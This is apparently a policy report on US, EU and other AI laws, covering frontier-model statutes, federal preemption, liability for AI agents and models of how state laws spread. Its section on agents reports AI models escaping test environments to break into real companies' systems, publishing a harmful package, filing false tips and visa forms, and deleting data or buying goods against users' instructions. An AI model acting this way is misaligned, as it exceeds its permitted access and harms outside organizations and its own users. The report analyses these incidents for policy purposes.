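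Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they test for these risks and what they do about them. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use only internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Employees who work on these risks are protected if they report them.

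According to the Assembly committee, Wiener made concessions to opponents late in the process. He dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that must publish a framework.

### New York and Illinois

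New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, only after legislative leaders agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced thresholds based on computing costs with California's $500 million revenue test, lowered the penalties, and gave oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

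Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which copies most of California's definitions word for word and adds a yearly independent audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

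The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework and the law's publication rules. The law sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company with a weak one could pass its audit. An audit can still reveal that a company has not done what it promised in its framework.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
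| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the full duties | All developers of covered models | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Yes | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
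| Start | None | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later |

The three laws in force or on their way may cover very few companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed 10^26 operations by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The number has probably grown, and developers do not always disclose enough for outsiders to estimate it.

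But a few companies train nearly all the most capable models and sell them nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard. A twenty-fifth state with the same law would add little, just as the last few breach notification laws added little, so the half-adoption time matters less for frontier models than for phone bans.

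### Why the narrower bills passed

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. New York's passed the stricter version of the RAISE Act, which the governor insisted on rewriting. A forecast based on what legislators support would have predicted stronger laws, and sooner.

The narrower bills placed a much lighter burden on companies because they left out the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement, the duties on computing providers and the large penalties. CSIS finds that the remaining duties resemble what leading developers already did voluntarily, and that the bills with the heaviest duties failed. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* cites a Politico account of months of intense talks between California and the AI industry before SB 53 passed.

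Companies changed their positions accordingly. Anthropic supported SB 53, although two business groups opposed it and three others wanted changes. OpenAI had fought SB 1047 but supported the Illinois bill, as did Anthropic, according to the Daily Herald. The final Senate vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and the Illinois bill passed almost unanimously.

Illinois complicates this explanation because its bill includes an audit, which opponents had removed in both California and New York. Companies may have accepted the audit because it was mild. Another possible reason is that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software flaws on its own. CSIS says this alarmed the White House enough to consider reviewing powerful models before release, though the White House's June order made such reviews voluntary. The Illinois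 legislature finished its bill within weeks of the Mythos news, which is consistent with a focusing event, but there is no direct evidence that the news won votes.

### Laws that shrank after they passed

The 2024 AI Acts of Colorado and the European Union cover much more than catastrophic risk. Both regulate "high-risk" uses such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. Legislators have since postponed or weakened those rules.

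Colorado's act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but asked legislators to rework it. They failed to agree on a new version in a 2025 special session and only moved the start date to June 30, 2026 (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies). In May 2026 the legislature replaced the act with a narrower law that drops the duty of care and mainly requires telling people about automated decisions.

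The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in 2026. The technical standards those rules depend on were not ready in time, and European governments worried about burdening their companies. The EU did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which include risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity for the most powerful ones.

| Law | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
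|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act | February 1, 2026 | Replaced; narrower law starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| EU rules on high-risk uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| EU rules on high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The EU's rules for AI models are stricter than any American state's. Their strongest duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The model rules have stayed on schedule, although they were more novel than the act's high-risk rules. They affect only a few companies, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of employers, banks and manufacturers.

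Enactment dates can therefore exaggerate how fast a legislature has acted. Colorado seemed to be an early mover in 2024, but the duties it originally enacted never took effect.

### Federal attempts to stop state laws

In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version made this a condition of some federal broadband money. On July 1 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Hayden notes that a later attempt, through the annual defense bill, also failed.

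President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome." It also told the Commerce Department to list such laws and threatened to withhold broadband and other grants from states that had them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, dismissed the threat, telling the Associated Press, "we're pretty independent."

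ABC News reported that by June 2026 the White House had shown no sign of suing a state itself or withholding money from one. It came closest in Colorado, where the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that xAI had brought in April against the state's AI Act. Colorado replaced the act the next month, so federal pressure may have helped weaken one law, though Governor Polis had wanted to change it for two years.

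The order is weak partly because a president alone cannot preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order. The threat to withhold grants is weak for a similar reason. Under *South Dakota v. Dole*, Congress must state grant conditions clearly, and it did not mention state AI laws when it created the broadband program in 2021.

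In March 2026 the administration published a "national policy framework" that urged Congress to preempt burdensome state laws. The most serious attempt since then is a draft bill from June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the largest developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Leading members of both parties criticized the draft within days, and Congress has not passed any preemption law.

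Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect states to keep passing different laws but think a federal standard has become more likely. A federal standard would not necessarily need to override the three state laws on frontier models, which already let a company comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard. Illinois accepts one only if it includes independent audits.

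The best argument for preemption is that a company cannot follow fifty sets of rules. Testifying at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer warned Congress of more than 1,000 pending state bills and argued that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." Hayden replies that few bills become law and fewer bind companies. Of the 276 AI-related laws that states passed from 2023 to 2025, only 33, from 12 states, regulated developers or businesses that use AI. The argument for preemption is weakest for frontier models, because the three states that regulate them chose nearly identical rules.

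### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would go much further than any state law. It would ban superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, along with systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

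Reason magazine's November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* objects that the ban's list of precursors would cover existing AI systems. Supporters could reply that a ban limited to systems that already exceed human abilities would come too late.

The bill is very unlikely to pass in this form. It would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who considers much milder state laws too burdensome. In California, a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have allowed development to continue. Casar seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since he named a narrower ban in November as a priority for the next Congress. It would cover only recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. A narrower bill has better odds, but Trump could still veto it until he leaves office in January 2029.

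### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and change is slow and expensive. The hand-held phone bans fit this pattern well. When New York passed the first one, millions of drivers already made calls from their cars.

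Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out wrong. Disclosure duties would be easier to correct than a licensing system or a ban. They also help with the other half of the dilemma, because they can produce the information that legislators lack, as breach notification laws did.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually skeptical of regulation, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It also holds developers to commitments that many had already made, so a company that has published a safety framework cannot quietly drop it when a competitor gets ahead.

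Thierer is the best-known defender of the opposite view. He argues that a patchwork of costly state rules would hurt the United States in its competition with China, and that some states have far too much influence over the national market. Newsom also argues, in his veto message, that a law written before the harm is understood may regulate the wrong thing and lead the public to believe that the danger is under control. Training compute, for example, is a poor measure of danger if smaller models become just as capable. To address this, SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend new definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

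Colorado and the EU loosened or delayed their rules before the main duties began, so the record so far is evidence against critics' fear that early laws will be hard to undo. There is more reason to worry that a mild law will take the place of a stronger one, as Macinko and Silver suspected had happened with alcohol laws. Illinois's audit requirement slightly weakens that worry, because it strengthened a legislative model that was less than a year old.

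The two sides disagree most about what the first serious harm will look like. If harm from AI grows gradually, as harm from drivers using phones did, a legislature can wait for small accidents and then write a better-targeted law. If the first harm is a pandemic from an engineered virus, a legislature that waits for evidence will act only after the disaster. The International AI Safety Report, written by nearly 100 experts and quoted by the Assembly committee, calls this the "evidence dilemma." Nobody can settle the question from past laws, because none of the earlier hazards could have killed thousands of people at once.

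Disclosure laws would be most useful if they collected warnings from small incidents, and California's SB 53 does this less well than its supporters suggest. Its definition of a critical safety incident has four parts. The first two, theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model, count only if they lead to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has already happened. Only the fourth covers a near miss, when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Late amendments had narrowed the definition mostly to incidents that cause actual harm, and New York and Illinois kept California's approach. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody would usually fall outside the definition.

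## AI agents that cause harm in outside systems

From July 2026 onward, AI companies disclosed several cases of their agents breaking into other organizations' computers. The break-ins caused no known deaths or injuries, so the frontier-model laws probably did not require the companies to report them. Legislators know about this hazard mainly from what developers chose to publish. Laws that predate AI agents cover some of the harm, but they are clearer about who pays for an agent's unwanted purchase than for its accidental break-in.

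### Break-ins during security tests

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents responsible were its own, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). During an internal test, two OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers, according to CNAS, a Washington think tank (2026).

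The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes how Claude models entered three organizations' systems, beginning in April. The models were doing exercises that required breaking into simulated computers. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them.

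- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. It then used one security company's credentials to get further into that company's systems.
- A research model broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

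The search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August and disclosed on September 9. By then Anthropic had scanned about 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access in that test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on September 16 (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

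Anthropic's explanation of its own cases changed within six weeks. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and said the models arguably had good reason to think that everything was simulated. In September it withdrew much of that claim, after further experiments suggested that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. A legislator who read only the July account would have underestimated the models' role in the failures.

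### Unwanted actions on websites

Some incidents involved ordinary web pages. On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. It found no sign that they had accessed accounts or nonpublic information. Transluce, a research lab that investigated independently, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) adds that Transluce found activity aimed at other federal and state sites but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

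Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behavior, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and did not name the organizations involved, partly at their request.

More detail is public about two of the cases. On July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had asked to make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to detectives (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). A test model also filed 20 visa applications through a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them when they came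 to light (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

These cases cast some doubt on Anthropic's view that such break-ins are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything and released models have extra safeguards. The false tip came from a routine web task, with no instruction to attack.

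### Losses to people who use agents

Users' own agents had caused trouble earlier. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without asking him first.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database of more than a thousand executives and companies. He had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive apologized, and Lemkin restored the data. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, described how an agent called OpenClaw had started deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

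All three users published their own accounts within days. Incidents like theirs are hard to count, because most people who lose a file or a few dollars to an agent probably complain to the company or don't complain at all.

### The recognition date and the reporting delays

For harm to outside systems, the best recognition date is July 2026, when Hugging Face and OpenAI made their disclosures. For harm to an agent's own user, July 2025 is reasonable because the Replit case drew wide coverage, though counting the egg purchase would move the date to February 2025.

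| Incident | When it happened | When the affected party learned of it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of eggs | February 2025 | Almost at once | The user |
| Replit database | July 2025 | Almost at once | The user |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January 2026 | August or September 2026 | The developer |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | April 2026 at the earliest | July 27, 2026, for two of the three | The developer |
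| Hugging Face breach | By mid-July 2026 | By July 16, 2026 | The affected company |
| First visa application | May 2026 | By mid-October 2026 | The developer |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18, 2026 | October 7, 2026 | The developer |

Users noticed almost immediately, but outsiders often didn't notice at all. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had detected nothing, and the Philadelphia police learned of the tip 81 days after it arrived. Hugging Face is the only outsider in the table that detected the intrusion on its own. Most of the delay came before anyone checked, and the developers reported quickly once they looked. Anthropic began its search on July 23, found three break-ins by the next day and sent notices on July 27.

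### What legislators can see

Legislators who voted on phone bans at least had national crash totals, and federal agencies track aviation incidents and medical device failures. AI had no comparable central database in December 2025, when the nonprofit Future Society called for one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

A company that knows its AI agent has caused harm in an outside system can usually stay silent, as companies could about data breaches before notification laws. Those laws would not have ensured disclosure in the Opus 4.7 case, where the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. They place the duty to notify on the organization that held the data, which had not noticed the theft, and not on the developer of the intruding model.

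California's emergency services office and the EU's AI Office do collect reports of serious incidents, but only from developers of the most capable models.

In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, told AI companies to report and immediately fix rogue behavior. The visa applications prompted the order, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system to warn the government early of breaches and other problems, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The group's first official meeting, on October 15, started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027, and the officials discussed no new laws or rules. Companies may comply anyway, since few would want to annoy this White House, but the order does not appear to rest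 on any statute that penalizes companies for failing to report.

Voluntary disclosure has still spread further than one might expect. OpenAI's announcement led to Anthropic's review, and several competitors made similar announcements in the following weeks. ChoicePoint's 2005 disclosure similarly led other companies to report breaches, but a statute had required ChoicePoint to disclose.

The agent record is better than the crash record in one respect. Developers keep complete transcripts of what a model did, so an investigator can go through a break-in step by step. But developers control access to the transcripts. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent testing organization, examine its four cases for an initial eight weeks.

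Nobody knows how often customers' AI agents cause harm in ordinary use. In Anthropic's first search, 6 of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, about one in 23,500, but those runs were security exercises with the released models' safeguards switched off, so they are not a sound basis for estimating this.

### Who pays for an unauthorized purchase

Suppose Dana, who lives in Ohio, tells a shopping agent to find a replacement laptop and check with her before buying. Without checking, the agent buys a $1,400 laptop on her credit card from a shop that refuses returns.

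The word "agent" is misleading here because in law it means a person who acts for someone else, who can often disown what the agent did without authority. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. Dana therefore can't argue that her AI agent exceeded its authority, as she might with an employee.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 states have adopted, supports the same conclusion. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person's review, and two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew of it. According to the drafters' comments, the user of a tool is generally responsible for its results, but the drafters foresaw programs able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically" and left courts to adapt the law to them. The federal E-SIGN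 Act of 2000 recognizes these contracts if the program's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind. Dana could argue that a purchase against her instructions is not attributable to her, but the shop would probably win because it could not have known about those instructions.

The protections for buyers who make mistakes also fit Dana's case badly. The 1999 act lets a person cancel some transactions after making an error while dealing with the other side's program, such as a checkout page that offers no chance to correct an order, but here Dana's own program made the error. Federal law caps a cardholder's loss at $50 only when another person uses the credit card without authority, and that doesn't cover Dana because a program isn't a person and she gave it the card. A buyer in the EU or Britain would usually be better off, because the law there lets buyers return most online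 purchases within 14 days.

That leaves the company that sold her the agent, which may have broken its contract if it promised that the agent would ask before buying. But OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have capped its liability at $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever is more. A subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 toward the laptop.

### Who pays for deleted data

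Suppose Dana runs a small accounting business, and her AI agent deletes a client's records while tidying her files. The client can sue her for breach of contract. She can't easily blame the agent, because it is a tool she uses, like her filing cabinet. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website chatbot, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

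The client would have a harder time winning against the developer because the two have no contract. The client would have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Courts in many states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, and they disagree on whether lost data counts as damaged property. The developer would also point out that Dana gave the agent permission to delete files and kept no backup.

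| Law | The laptop | The deleted records | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Dana probably owes the shop | Dana owes the client | Developers cap what they owe Dana |
| Electronic-transactions laws | Probably uphold the sale | Not relevant | No right to undo an error by one's own agent |
| Credit-card law | Probably no protection | Not relevant | Protects only against misuse by a person |
| Negligence | Weak claim, because the loss is financial | Possible claim against the developer | Courts disagree on whether data is property |
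| Computer-crime law | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply, since Dana allowed access | Requires intent |
| State frontier-model laws | Don't apply | Don't apply | Cover only catastrophic risks |

### Who pays for a break-in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the obvious law to apply when an AI agent enters a stranger's computers. It punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and it lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. In the 2026 tests, apparently nobody at the companies meant the models to attack a real organization, so it's hard to see how a prosecutor could prove intent unless a company carried on after learning what its model was doing.

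The act applies more easily to deliberate use, such as when a company openly chooses where to send its agent. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 because its Comet browser kept shopping on Amazon for customers after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. A federal judge found in March 2026 that Amazon was likely to succeed, even though the customers had given the agent permission to use their accounts. Perplexity appealed.

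Victims of an accidental break-in have a better chance if they sue for negligence. Anthropic made negligence easier to prove by publishing the precautions that it and its contractor could have taken, such as checking every internet connection beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran. After the July disclosures, any developer that runs such tests carelessly will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. A victim still has to know that the break-in happened and show a loss large enough to be worth suing over.

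### Statutes on autonomous AI

No American state appears to have passed a law written mainly for AI agents. A report on 2026 bills by the trade group CCIA, as Jones describes it, covers safety guardrails, chatbots, children's safety, watermarking and digital replicas, but has no separate category for agents. It does mention proposals to make developers broadly liable for what AI systems produce, and CCIA expects more bills in 2027.

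A few statutes deal with autonomous acts in a sentence or two. Under a 2024 Utah law, a company that breaks consumer-protection rules can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI committed the violation. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, goes further by barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so AB 316 removes one defense and creates no new duty. It would help Dana's client in California, but only against that argument.

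Other measures keep a person in charge of particular decisions. In September 2026 the California legislature sent the governor SB 947, a bill to stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. According to Tobey and colleagues, a companion health bill would have stopped AI tools from independently performing clinical work that requires a license. Neither bill addresses agents that access other people's computers without permission.

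Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would let people sue AI developers under product-liability rules, which could avoid some of the problems with negligence claims.

| | Laws on AI agents |
|---|---|
| Recognition date | July 2026 (outside systems), or July 2025 (users' losses) |
| First state law written mainly for agents | None by December 2026 |
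| First state law on a related defense | 2024 (Utah), or 2025 (California, for all civil claims) |
| First-law lag | Not yet known, or negative |

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC is using its existing powers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began over the summer. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

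The FTC can act against deceptive claims and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Advertising agents as safe while hiding evidence to the contrary could count as deception, and an agent spending customers' money without asking could count as an unfair practice. The break-ins fit these rules less naturally, because most of the victims weren't the companies' customers. Still, an FTC settlement can impose duties that no legislature has voted on, and Anthropic has warned that the investigation could force changes in how it designs its models.

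### Europe, Asia and the British proposal

The EU's AI Act has no separate chapter on agents, but a model's autonomy and its access to tools are among the criteria for deciding whether it faces the strictest rules. The EU dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It lets people claim compensation for destroyed data, but not for data used in their work. If an agent wiped an accountant's family photographs, its producer could be liable, but the loss of her client's accounts would not count.

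Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends limiting what agents can access and requiring human approval at important steps. South Korea's general AI law, which took effect the same month, has no separate rules for agents.

Britain has no general AI statute. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), proposes a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain plans to pursue the compact while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

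The disclosure part would address the worst gap in the agent record, but G20 agreements are normally political commitments that no court can enforce. A parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first (Business Quarter, 2026). Any binding British duty will therefore probably have to wait for those talks.

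## What hundreds of state laws show about speed and its causes

No state has a law written mainly for AI agents, so any estimate of when such laws will spread depends on how states dealt with earlier hazards. The table below lists seven kinds of law by how long they took to reach half the states, shortest first, then two kinds that fewer than twenty-five states have passed.

| Law | First-law lag | Half-adoption time | States that have it | Injury data when states acted | Organized opposition | Federal role |
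|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle helmets | About 25 years | 1 to 2 years | 17 (47 in 1975) | Study of army riders | Riders' groups | Sanction until 1976 |
| Texting while driving | Under 1 year, or 10 | 3 years | 49 | Thin | Little | Summit in 2009, small grants from 2012 |
| Data breach notices | Under 6 months, or 4 years | About 3½ years | 50 | Almost none before the laws | Businesses wanted one federal rule | None |
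| Sexual deepfakes | Under 2 years | About 5 years | 48 | Individual cases | Little before 2026 | Act in 2025, after at least 32 states |
| Political deepfakes | Under 2 years, or negative | 6 years | 33, though courts struck some down | One well-known robocall | Free-speech lawsuits | None |
| 0.08% alcohol limit | 6 years, for the first drunk-driving law | 18 or 21 years | 50 | Strong | Alcohol and restaurant businesses | Bonuses in 1998, sanction in 2000 |
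| Hand-held calls | 4 years | 22 years | 32 or 33 | One crash study, poor police records | Phone industry until 2009 | Small grants that did not require a general ban |
| Companion chatbots | 7 months, or about 2 years | Not reached | 12 | Lawsuits over deaths | Technology trade group | White House spared child-safety laws |
| Frontier models | About 2 years, or negative | Not reached | 3 | None | Developers, against the strictest bills | Order threatening state AI laws |

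Injury data explain little of this order. The 0.08 percent limit had the best evidence of any law in the table but still took about two decades to reach half the states. States banned texting while driving before anyone had measured how much it raised the risk of an actual crash. Macinko and Silver likewise found that states with more road deaths did not pass drunk-driving laws sooner.

Federal sanctions account for the speed of the helmet laws and for the late rush to the 0.08 percent limit. But texting bans, breach laws and both kinds of deepfake law reached half the states within six years without a federal sanction.

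A better guide to a law's speed is who has to change their behavior. The two slowest laws, on hand-held calls and the 0.08 percent blood alcohol limit, restrict things that millions of adult voters do, and police enforce them by stopping those voters on the road. Data breach laws place duties on companies, and deepfake laws mostly punish people whom few would defend. Helmet laws restrict ordinary riders and still spread fast, but Congress was threatening to withhold states' highway money at the time, and 27 states repealed or narrowed their laws soon after the threat ended.

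That explanation deserves only modest confidence. Seven of the nine laws have reached half the states, and there are about as many possible causes as laws, so several other explanations would fit equally well. Political scientists and economists have tried to get around this problem by pooling the adoption dates of dozens or hundreds of laws, most of them unrelated to technology.

### The Bass model

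Frank Bass published a model in 1969 to forecast sales of durable consumer goods. Applied to state laws, it is:

new adopters in a year = (a + b × share already adopted) × states still to adopt

The part in brackets is the chance that a state without the law adopts it that year. The number a represents outside pressure that reaches every state at once, such as a federal sanction or a disaster in the national news. The number b represents the influence of states on each other, which has more effect as more states adopt. "Share" is the number of states that have adopted the law divided by the number that ever will. Researchers have to estimate that second number along with a and b.

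If a is zero, the model is the same as Gray's equation and produces an S-shaped curve. If b is zero, adoption is fastest at the start and slows as fewer states remain. Epidemiologists similarly distinguish between a disease that passes from person to person and an outbreak in which many people drink from the same contaminated well.

In *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Boushey (2012) estimated the model for 81 policies that at least ten states had adopted before 2009. Punctuated equilibrium theory holds that policy usually changes slowly but sometimes changes in a burst when attention suddenly shifts to a problem. The years to half adoption in the last column are calculated from Boushey's separate results for four policies.

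| Policy | a | b | Estimated eventual adopters | Years to half of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle helmets, 1967–85 | 0.314 | 0.957 | 53 | 1.3 |
| Charter schools, 1991–2004 | 0.018 | 0.625 | 39 | 5.6 |
| Restaurant smoking bans, 1981–2000 | 0.014 | 0.192 | 37 | 13.4 |
| Amber Alerts, 1999–2006 | 0.000 | 3.012 | 48 | About 3 or more |

The time to half adoption follows from the model:

years to half = ln(2 + b/a) ÷ (a + b)

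For charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, b/a is 34.7, and the model predicts that half of the eventual adopters will have acted after 5.6 years (ln(34.7 + 2) / 0.643). It predicts 0.7 new adopters a year at the start (0.018 × 39) and 6.5 a year at the halfway point. Doubling a would bring the halfway point forward by about one year, and doubling b by more than two.

The formula doesn't work for Amber Alerts, the public bulletins about abducted children, because their *a* is rounded to 0.000, and with *a* at exactly zero no state would ever go first. Any positive value that rounds to 0.000 gives a halfway point of roughly three years or later.

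The helmet result agrees with the historical record, in which the twenty-fifth state acted a year or two after the first. The estimate of 53 eventual adopters is impossibly high, although its margin of error includes 50. For smoking bans, neither a nor b is statistically different from zero, so 13.4 years is a rough figure.

### What Boushey's estimates can support

Two errors in the paper could mislead anyone who reuses its numbers. The printed equation multiplies b by the number of states that have adopted a law, but the estimates make sense only if b is multiplied by the share of states. Once ten states had adopted charter school laws, the printed equation would predict about 184 more adopting per year, while using the share gives about five. One table also gives the average of a as 0.22, while another table and the text give 0.02. The lower figure must be right, because Boushey describes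 charter schools, with an a of 0.018, as typical.

The clearest result concerns the three policies that spread through major federal grants or mandates: helmet laws, aid to families with dependent children and aid to the disabled. Their average a was 0.24, about twelve times the average for all 81 policies, though Boushey warned that three policies are a small sample.

The value of b, which measures how quickly laws spread among states on their own, averaged 1.03 for all policies and about 1.3 for eight child-welfare policies, but only 0.35 for three tobacco rules and 0.27 for five licensing rules for professions. Tobacco companies and licensed professions are organized interests with money at stake, whereas few legislators want to vote against protecting children. The rapid spread of laws on sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots is consistent with this pattern. However, the differences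 between the policy groups were significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 percent.

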